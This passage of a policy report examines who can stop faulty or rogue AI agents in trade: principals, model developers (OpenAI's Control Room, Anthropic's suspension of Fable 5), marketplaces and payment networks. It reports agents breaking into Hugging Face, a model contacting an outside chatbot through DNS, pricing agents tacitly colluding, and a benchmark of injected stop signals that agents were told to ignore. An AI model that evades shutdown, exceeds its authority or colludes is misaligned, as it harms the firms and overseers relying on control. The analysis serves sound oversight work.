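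TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several other vendors whose products stop agents at different points. Straiker's can suspend a single agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security's can disable one agent without disturbing the others. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. TechRadar reports no tests of how well any of these products works. Judging by these descriptions, they also act only within the customer's systems, so the customer must still tell its bank and suppliers that it has stopped the agent.

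Ariel Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, made a different criticism in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He accepted CrowdStrike's comparison of the product to a brake, but "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He argued that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterward what it did. Parnes has an interest in saying so, because his company works in the same industry. But the manufacturer's fault ran for four hours because nobody had noticed it, so a better stop button would not have ended it sooner.

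Some principals will have no tool of their own for stopping an agent. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the firm's head of technology may press the button when the AI is part of business software the firm has bought. If a firm's purchasing agent came as a feature of its accounting package, the firm's only quick way to stop it might be whatever setting the vendor chose to include.

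### Official advice on preparing a stop

Firms can find out what to prepare from two sets of official advice published in 2026. The NCSC issued interim recommendations on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted outside their instructions, and plans to replace them with formal guidance. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes its central demand, that an organization should always be able to "pull the plug" and stop an agent immediately. The NCSC means more than closing the program. Gulf News notes that the emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the servers that run its model.

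The NCSC's earlier guidance, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarizes, asks organizations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The August advice adds that others should easily see whose agent they are dealing with. A supplier that receives 30 odd orders a minute could then ring the right company. Harshil Parikh of the software security firm Checkmarx, whom Professional Security also quotes, compared an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends, and said someone has to be able to stop it "without a meeting".

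The American advice comes from the federal agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. They add that the practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. So the manufacturer is not the main audience, but parts of the advice suit it well.

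The agencies want a shutdown policy to cover misbehavior by the agent, outages of the monitoring system and tampering with that system, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under such a policy, the firm would pause the agent if the manufacturer's order log went down at night, even if it had seen no fault in the agent. Before a restart, operators should check that the monitors, the logs, the limits on network access and the shutdown mechanism itself are working. They should also preserve enough of the system to investigate what happened, which is a reason not to stop an agent by wiping its server.

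The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies or controls. Their examples include unauthorized financial transactions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider manipulated the agent, for example by hiding a command in a web page it reads. If a dishonest seller tricked the purchasing agent into ordering 30 times a minute, that would not count as a control incident, but the firm would need to stop the agent in the same way. A firm that borrows the definition for its own shutdown policy should widen it to cover manipulation by outsiders.

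In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's chief operating officer objects that the guide's monitoring advice covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but omits identities and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through these, so the objection is strong for any firm whose agent can spend money.

### Why the principal may stop too late or not at all

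Even a well-prepared principal can act only on what it notices. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, has warned that relying on detection after an incident will not be enough. The TechRadar piece reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. It also reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, though the company may have known about it for part of that time. Most businesses have far fewer people to watch their agents than these companies do.

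One remedy is to make stopping the default. Gulf News reports that, for its most severe alerts, OpenAI should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. With the same rule and a working alert, the manufacturer would have lost about $180,000 instead of $1.44 million, but a household has no responders to page.

A principal may also assume too early that the trouble is over. Gulf News warns that a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still processing earlier instructions, so the principal should check for scheduled jobs before restarting anything.

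Some harms cannot be seen from inside any one firm. A hundred manufacturers might rent the same model, and their agents might all react to a rumor of shortage by ordering three months' supply of the same part. Each order would look like a sensible precaution to the firm whose agent placed it, but together the orders could triple the price. A firm that stopped its own agent would go without parts and would not bring the price down.

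A principal may also notice a problem and choose to let its agent continue. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by ethically dubious means. Blycha and colleagues concede that a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not catch such an agent if it made its money by misleading customers. Its owner has little reason to stop it because the customers bear the cost, whereas Knight Capital lost its own money in 2012.

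Payment rules can further weaken a consumer's incentive to stop an agent. Goodwin observes that a consumer who simply dislikes what an agent bought has a reason to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery in order to dispute the charge under Regulation Z. The consumer can let the agent keep buying, keep the purchases that turn out well and try to make merchants cover the rest. A reliable record of when the consumer withdrew the agent's authority would help merchants contest these disputes, since it would show that the consumer had not yet stopped the agent when it made the purchase.

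## The model developer as the holder

A principal may be asleep when its agent goes wrong, or may earn too much from the agent to want to stop it. The developer of the underlying model can often intervene. An agent on a rented model sends the developer a request each time it decides its next step, and the developer can refuse a single request or cut off all of the model's customers at once.

### From one request to a whole model

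Blocking a single request is the narrowest measure. Developers already do this with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject or risk. Perez notes that Anthropic put classifiers in front of its Claude Fable 5 model to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A developer could also refuse any request to draft an order above a certain sum, but it would have to choose the sum without knowing the customer's business. The agent's program could then split the order in two or ask again.

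The developer can also take the wider measure of suspending a key or an account. Each request carries a key that identifies the account to bill, so suspending the key stops everything that uses it. Suppose a software company builds purchasing agents for 400 manufacturers and runs them all on one key. If the developer sees a strange burst of requests on that key and suspends it to stop the faulty agent, it also stops the agents of the other 399 firms. A separate key for each firm would solve this, but only the software company can arrange that.

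The developer can also disable a capability. Agents act through tool calls, which are formatted requests that the agent's program carries out, such as an instruction to place an order. Without tool calls, the purchasing agent could still compare prices and write a recommendation for a manager to approve. In July 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI took a similar step in its research clusters, pausing runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

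The developer can stop a model's output for everyone for a few hours, or withdraw the model altogether. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, could also oblige developers to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, according to Anadolu Agency. In a market, such a switch would often be the best choice. If an update introduced a fault, going back a version would remove it and let the agents keep trading.

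### OpenAI's Control Room

In OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, the company described a central system for stopping its own models. It covers every research job at OpenAI in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which records the approved safety case for the job (the argument that it is safe to run) and returns an ID.
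2. The job attaches this ID to every request it sends to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

The job's own program keeps running after the stop and can still send requests, but it gets no more answers. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI placed the control at the engines because researchers write their own job code and change it often, and OpenAI didn't want a critical protection to depend on that code. The engines are fewer and more uniform. One ID covers all the models a job uses, so the job cannot avoid the stop by switching from one OpenAI model to another.

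The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the post's promise that a job can make no further progress at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop instruction. The delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions temporarily so the system doesn't have to check them again on every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

In 35 seconds, the manufacturer's faulty agent would place 17 or 18 more orders worth about $3,500, a small sum compared with the $1.44 million it spent in the four hours before anyone noticed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to stops, and no independent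 test results, so the 35-second figure is the company's own claim.

Control Room cannot undo what a job has already done. As with any cutoff of a model's output, orders already sent still stand, and the program may still send orders the model has drafted.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that at launch this applied only to research on the most advanced models, with other research to follow within days. It also reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. A second model watches the training of every frontier model and can order a stop. According to OpenAI, such a monitor in September caught a model that had contacted an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup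 system.

Customers' agents do not run under Control Room. Raj reports that OpenAI serves customers from separate, more centralized infrastructure, which already has its own way to take a model down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats research, internal use and external deployment as stages with different safeguards. So the 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's research. Control Room is still good evidence that a developer can make every request depend on a central permission and withdraw that permission from one job, even if the job's program doesn't cooperate. Nothing in the design seems specific to research, so a developer could presumably build the same system for customers.

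The developer would find it hard to decide when to use the switch. In research, OpenAI knows what each job is for and bears the loss from a mistaken stop. It would know little about a customer's agent beyond its API key, and if it stopped an agent that was working properly, somebody outside the company would lose money. Refusing every request when the permission service breaks down would also suit a market badly. A research lab can lose an afternoon's experiments, but if the permission service for customers failed for an afternoon, every agent on the developer's models would stop buying and selling.

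### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to stop two models at once for reasons unrelated to trade. One was Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public on 9 June. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a few security teams and infrastructure companies through a joint program with the US government.

Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and ordered it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to reporters that the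 Commerce Department sent the letter. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The directive did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Sorting by nationality would be even harder for agents. A purchasing agent that runs at night has nobody at the keyboard, and it isn't obvious whether to count the nationality of the firm, the employee who set the agent up or the engineers who maintain it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A developer with such controls could have kept its American customers connected.

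Anthropic complied but objected to the grounds. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. The method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

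More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard of evidence. It doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything new. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

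Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view. But according to Perez, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders cannot weigh its evidence against the company's. Based on the public account, the stop looks badly out of proportion to the finding.

Access came back in stages. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and access to Fable returned on 30 June, with worldwide redeployment on 1 July. The models had been unavailable for up to 19 days. Perez thinks current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of gradual return, which depended on evidence that the company had dealt with the problem.

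A gradual return would matter even more in a market. Suppose a thousand firms' purchasing agents lose their model for 19 days and all get it back in the same minute. Each agent finds stock low and orders immediately, so the sellers face nearly three weeks of demand in an hour. A developer could avoid this by restoring access in groups, but it would need to know which customers trade with each other.

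### Rival firms on one model

The directive was aimed at foreigners and at hacking, but it would also have stopped an American firm's agent from ordering printer paper if the agent ran on Fable. When a developer shuts off a model, it stops every customer's use of that model. Some of those customers will be competitors, and some will be on opposite sides of the same deal.

In a hypothetical marketplace for industrial parts, 100 buyers' agents are each negotiating with a different seller's agent. Forty of the buyers and 50 of the sellers use the same model, which they chose without regard to whom they would trade with. If the developer withdraws the model, 60 buyers' agents remain, but on average half of them are dealing with a seller whose agent has stopped. Only about 30 of the 100 negotiations can continue, although 55% of the agents are still running.

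The remaining agents can look for new partners, but there are 60 buyers for 50 sellers. If each seller has enough parts for one buyer, ten buyers go without, and the price probably rises as they compete. Firms that rent from another developer can profit while their competitors are absent. A marketplace that suspends trading avoids this because it stops everyone at once. When a developer withdraws, the marketplace stays open with an arbitrary part of its traders missing, and the developer cannot close it.

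Firms can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready. OpenAI's experience suggests that work moves readily to other models when a company has them. In August 2026 it restricted its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. The next week, it allocated 59.2% less computing power to them and 17.2% more to its other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported. These were one company's own workloads, however, and a manufacturer that had never tested its backup would probably take longer to switch.

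A backup model also weakens a halt that the developer was right to impose. If the manufacturer's agent over-orders because its stock records are wrong, a second model will read the same records and draft the same 30 orders a minute. If the fault is in the first model, switching fixes it. The developer's cutoff is therefore most useful against defects in its own product, which are also likely to make many customers' agents go wrong together.

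### What the developer can see across its customers

The best argument for making the developer a holder is that it could in principle detect patterns across firms and marketplaces. When a hundred manufacturers' agents react to the same rumor of shortage, each firm sees only its own orders, and a marketplace sees only the orders placed there. The developer could in principle notice a hundred unrelated accounts drafting the same order within an hour. It also has the technical means to act, and a few developers could together reach a great many agents.

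A developer's ability to look for abuse depends on what data its customers let it keep. Some OpenAI customers have Zero Data Retention, under which the company does not store their content. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to search for serious abuse among these customers. Its systems would analyze content held in the customer's own infrastructure, or in storage locked with the customer's keys, then discard the data and keep only narrow signals of any abuse. OpenAI staff would not see the content. Anthropic took a blunter approach with Fable, requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and admitted that this hurt its relations with them.

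Both companies designed these measures to catch misuse such as hacking. To detect a buying panic, the developer would have to compare what its customers are ordering, in what quantities and at what prices. Firms keep this information from their competitors and might reasonably refuse to let a common supplier pool it. Even if they agreed, the developer would see only draft orders. It would not know how much stock the firms held, whether the orders went through, or whether the rumored shortage was real.

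Concentration also has a drawback, because a government that wants a quick stop will go to the few companies that can deliver one, and it may not need a formal order. Shortly after the Fable directive, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary agreements.

### Cutoffs for commercial reasons

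A developer can use the same controls against a customer for business reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. It gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. SpaceX also produces the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, about eleven weeks later.

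Cursor's product writes code, but a firm whose trading agents run on a rented model faces the same risk of losing access because a competitor of the developer bought the firm. The developer's conflict of interest would be greater if it also sold a shopping agent, as OpenAI did with Operator, since cutting off a rival's agent could send that rival's customers to the developer.

The eleven weeks' notice in the Cursor announcement suggests a rule that would limit abuse. That is enough time to find and test a replacement, and a developer acting for commercial reasons seldom needs to move faster. A contract or a law could require that much notice for any commercial cutoff and allow immediate cutoffs only for safety, with written reasons. But a developer could call a commercial decision a safety decision, so someone independent would have to be able to check the reasons afterward. Nobody outside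 the government could do that with the Fable directive.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer's power depends on running the model itself. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers. If the manufacturer did so, its purchasing agent would send no requests for the developer to refuse. The developer could take the file off its website and publish a corrected version, but every existing copy would keep working, with the same faults. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this, because it covers only developers that operate a system and offer it to outside users as a service.

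Many firms that use an open-weight model will still rent it from a hosting company, because they don't want to buy the hardware. The host can then refuse requests much as a developer would. But a firm that dislikes one host's decision can take the same model to another host, which it cannot do with a model that only one company serves.

The developer's stop doesn't reach downloaded models, so it is weakest against the people most determined to avoid it. Someone who builds an agent to defraud sellers has good reason to run it on a downloaded model. Honest firms may do the same, since after June 2026 a local copy is a sensible precaution against losing a rented model at 90 minutes' notice. If a firm will not stop an agent it runs this way, someone else has to refuse the agent's orders or payments.

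## The marketplace as the holder

A marketplace can refuse an agent's orders whatever model the agent runs on, including one the principal has downloaded to its own computers. The orders have to pass through the marketplace's software, so neither the principal nor the developer needs to cooperate. But a marketplace earns money from the trades it would stop, and it may compete with the companies whose agents it shuts out.

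### From refusing entry to closing the venue

| Measure | Effect on the faulty purchasing agent | Nearest power of a stock exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry | It never buys there | Exchanges deal only with members, who answer for their clients' orders |
| Limit the rate of orders | At two orders a minute, the firm loses $400 a minute instead of $6,000 | Caps on how many orders a member may send each second |
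| Suspend the account | It places no new orders there | Suspending a member, with a kill switch for its open orders |
| Freeze a product category | It cannot buy those goods, and neither can anyone else | Pausing trade in one stock |
| Close the venue | Nobody can trade there | A circuit breaker for the whole market |

A rate limit does the least harm if the marketplace imposes it by mistake. At two orders a minute, the faulty agent would have spent $96,000 in four hours instead of $1.44 million, while a firm stocking up before a storm could still place 120 orders an hour. But a national retailer would need a much higher limit, so the marketplace would have to base each customer's limit on its order history, which new customers don't have.

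Suspending an agent is messier on a marketplace than on an exchange. An exchange can cancel a member's open orders with little harm because nobody has accepted them yet. On a marketplace, the seller may have accepted the order within seconds. The marketplace then has to either leave the manufacturer with goods it doesn't want or cancel the sale even though the seller may already have packed them.

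A marketplace that freezes a category has to decide where the category ends. A stock is the same on every exchange, but a factory that can't buy one kind of glove can usually use another.

Exchanges also face more outside control than marketplaces do. In the United States, a firm that an exchange bars can ask the SEC to review the decision. A marketplace writes its own terms of service, and a customer it suspends often has little recourse beyond its complaints process and the courts.

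### What it sees and what it misses

A marketplace sees both sides of each trade, which helps it tell a fault from a real need. If 200 manufacturers suddenly want the same part, the cause probably lies outside any one of them, but a fault is more likely if one manufacturer that usually places six orders a week starts placing 30 a minute. In the rumored shortage, where a hundred manufacturers' agents all order three months' supply, the marketplace can see how much stock the sellers have listed. It could limit each buyer to one month's supply, which no buyer could arrange alone.

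The marketplace can also look for sellers' agents that have stopped competing. Two pricing agents may each learn that a price cut only provokes another one, and settle on a high price without exchanging a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those were older algorithms, and the evidence for agents built on language models comes from simulations. Still, the sellers have no reason to stop a pattern that raises their profits, so somebody else has to notice prices moving together.

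The marketplace cannot see an agent's instructions. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes during several days of bargaining that it meant $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The marketplace would see an ordinary sale. It could prevent such a sale by requiring the agent to check its authority again just before committing, but it still would not know whether the buyer wanted the servers.

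The marketplace also cannot see what the agent does on other sites. It might see the manufacturer's agent place one sensible order for filters while the same agent places that order on five other marketplaces.

### The Australian framework for agents from several organizations

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research body, wrote their framework for Australia's industry department, which published it on 10 August 2026. They sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organization runs every agent and can stop them all. At the other extreme, agents meet strangers on the open internet with nobody in charge. In a marketplace, which falls in between, each firm governs its own agents and accepts the marketplace's rules.

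No organization in the middle tier can oversee the whole market. A firm cannot inspect or stop another firm's agent, or see that firm's logs. Once an agent has committed its firm to a deal, the firm cannot cancel the deal alone. Some failures arise only when agents interact, so a firm could check its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The framework's example is a market such as energy retail, where a few sellers offer much the same service. One seller cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the rush, the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. Reid and colleagues propose two measures that could damp it:

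- Mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, so that sellers, regulators and other agents have time to respond.
- Monitoring across marketplaces, which would measure how far agents switch together and trigger pauses or rate limits (tiered circuit breakers, in their terms).

They don't say how long the delay should be or report testing one. For the faulty purchasing agent, a one-hour delay with a right to cancel would have saved $360,000, because the orders placed in the hour before the manager noticed the fault would still have been open. The other $1.08 million would have gone through. A longer delay would save more but inconvenience anyone who needs a part the same day. Buyers' agents could also abuse the right to cancel by ordering from five sellers and cancelling the four most expensive orders.

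A marketplace can monitor its own venue, but finding someone to monitor across marketplaces is harder, because competitors would have to give their trading data to each other or to a third party. Reid and colleagues note that operators have no forum for organizing a joint halt and no clear legal cover for ordering one.

The framework also barely covers a marketplace that abuses its position. It sets aside market failures and treats any agents the marketplace introduces as ordinary participants. That seems too generous, since the marketplace also writes the rules and decides whom to suspend.

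### Whether a stop signal makes an agent halt

A marketplace controls the pages an agent reads, so it could place a stop signal there. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested this idea with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal details or probing a site for security holes, on seven purpose-built websites. They placed a signal on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped at once, stopped partway through the task, or continued to the end.

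The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant with its safety training removed. Without any signal, GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful tasks and Gemma4 completed 99.5%.

The best of the four types of signal, which a learning program selected, immediately halted an average of 47.1% of the agents that reached it. A type written by hand did almost as well, and the weakest halted 3.7%. The rate also varied widely by model. Averaged over all four types, it was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. The highest single result was 98.1%, for an agent on Grok-4.3 that could read images.

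Agents were much harder to stop when their operator had told them beforehand to ignore stop signals. This reduced the learned signal's success rate on Grok-4.3 from 71% to 31%. Someone who sends an agent to cheat sellers would presumably give it that instruction.

The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. With no signal on the page, GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks. It completed 22% with the learned signal and 0.8% with the signal that halted it most often on harmful tasks. Lee and colleagues consider selective halting an unsolved problem.

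These figures would probably be lower in real use, because the researchers made sure every agent saw the signal. They ran each test only once, and none of the eight categories of harmful task was runaway buying.

If a marketplace knows which account is at fault, suspending that account is better than sending a stop signal, because suspension works whether or not the agent obeys. A signal could be useful where the marketplace can't tell agents from human shoppers, since people need not notice it. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the signal to pages such as payment, where the harm is concentrated. But anyone who controls text that an agent reads can also give it a stop signal. A seller might put one in its own listing so that agents comparing prices give up before they reach a cheaper rival.

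### Amazon and Perplexity's Comet

The best-known attempt by a marketplace to keep out an agent is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*.

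Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

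Amazon won the first round of its case against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). If that reasoning had survived, a marketplace could have sent a letter telling an agent's operator to stop and then asked a court to enforce it, even if the user wanted the agent there.

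The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. The judges held that when a customer gives Comet's assistant a task on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either statute. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

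The ruling denied Amazon a court order but did not require it to admit anyone's agent. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court. That could matter because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out, the court decided only on the facts before it.

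The case is still open. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

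### When a safety stop excludes a rival

Amazon's security argument is not obviously a pretext. In late November, Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser recorded the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The allegation is unproven, and it concerns users' privacy more than Amazon's security. But an assistant that sends pictures of a logged-in account to another company's servers creates some risk. Amazon also loses advertising views when software does the shopping.

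A marketplace can have both motives at once, so it is easier to check whether it applies the same rule to its own agents than to settle which motive is the real one. If it bars outside assistants for sending account data elsewhere, its own assistant should meet the same standard. A stop should also be no broader than the fault requires. A burst of mistaken orders justifies suspending one account until its owner fixes the problem. Banning every agent from one developer requires evidence about the product as a whole, and a reason why a narrower measure, such as making the customer confirm each payment, would not be enough.

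On this test, Amazon's strongest point is its allegation that the agent was disguised. A marketplace cannot slow down agents, or ask their users to confirm payments, if the agents pose as people. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to shut out, so a developer that expects a ban has a reason to disguise its agent. A duty on agents to identify themselves would be fairer, and developers would probably comply with it more often, if marketplaces could not refuse agents merely for being agents.

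Secret rules make abuse harder to detect. For limits on a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want the trigger conditions hidden so that agents can't learn to stay just below them, but EU law requires trading venues to publish their policies on suspension. A marketplace could publish the grounds for a stop and show the exact thresholds only to an auditor.

A marketplace can also fail to halt an agent out of self-interest. If it charges sellers a 10% commission, it earns $600 for every minute the faulty purchasing agent runs, and it earns more on every sale when sellers' agents keep prices high.

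### Moving to the next marketplace

If one marketplace suspends the agent's account, the agent keeps running with the same instruction to buy supplies. Suppose four marketplaces sell what the manufacturer's agent wants, and each needs ten minutes to notice the burst of orders and suspend the account. If the agent moves to the next marketplace after each suspension, it spends $60,000 at each, or $240,000 in all. If it spreads its 30 orders a minute over all four from the start, each receives seven or eight a minute, and perhaps none reacts.

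A shared suspension list would cut the first loss to about $60,000, because the other three marketplaces could refuse the agent as soon as the first one added it to the list. If each marketplace also reported unusual bursts that didn't warrant a suspension, the four together might catch the second pattern. American stock exchanges already do something similar. When the exchange that lists a stock halts it for pending news, the others stop trading it too. They all agree on what the stock is and on which exchange decides, and the SEC oversees the arrangement.

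Marketplaces would first have to agree on whom to list. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent with a bad record can come back under a new identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A list would therefore need to name the principal behind each agent, which requires some form of registration.

The greater danger is that a list spreads mistakes. If one marketplace wrongly suspends the manufacturer, the firm can buy elsewhere. If the other three copy the suspension without looking at the evidence, the factory may run out of parts. Firms might try to get their competitors listed. Competing marketplaces could also face a complaint under competition law, since an agreement to refuse the same customer can amount to a boycott.

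In a cautious version of a shared list, each entry would give the reason and the evidence, and would expire after a day unless the marketplace that made it renewed it. Other marketplaces would respond to a listing for a suspected fault with a rate limit and a call to the firm, and would refuse automatically only for proven fraud. These measures would not cover suppliers that sell through their own websites. An agent that finds a supplier on a marketplace can order from it directly the next time, and no marketplace will see the order.

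## Payment networks and processors as the holder

An agent that leaves a marketplace and orders directly from suppliers still has to pay them. Most online shops accept cards, and a few networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, carry most card payments outside China. A network or a bank can therefore refuse an agent's charges at thousands of unrelated shops without having to prove anything first. Since 2010, governments and campaigners have repeatedly pressed payment companies to cut off people and businesses they objected to.

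### How an agent pays by card

An ordinary online card payment involves the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer), the card network and the bank that issued the card (the issuer). Many merchants also use a processor such as Stripe, which connects them to an acquirer and decides which merchants it will serve. When an agent makes the payment, the company that provides the agent is also involved.

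Developer documentation from Visa describes how these parties work together in Visa Intelligent Commerce, its system for agents:

1. The customer adds a card to the agent's app, and Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number for that agent to use. The issuer may first ask the customer for proof of identity, such as a one-time code, and can refuse.
2. The customer sets up a passkey, a login stored on their own device. Without one, the agent normally cannot go any further.
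3. The customer uses the passkey to approve an instruction that describes the purchase. The customer can change or cancel it later.
4. When the agent is ready to buy, it asks Visa for payment credentials. Visa checks the agent's digital signature against a registry.
5. The merchant sends the credentials through its acquirer to Visa, which asks the issuer to approve or decline the charge.

The token works only for one customer, using one card in one app on one device, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*. Visa also compares each attempted purchase with the customer's instruction.

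| Party | What it can refuse or cancel | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The instruction | Nothing |
| Merchant | The agent's order | Nothing at other shops |
| Acquirer or processor | The merchant's account | All card sales the merchant makes through it |
| Network | The agent company's registration | Purchases by all that company's agents on the network |
| Issuer | One charge, or the token | Nothing, if it leaves the card itself open |

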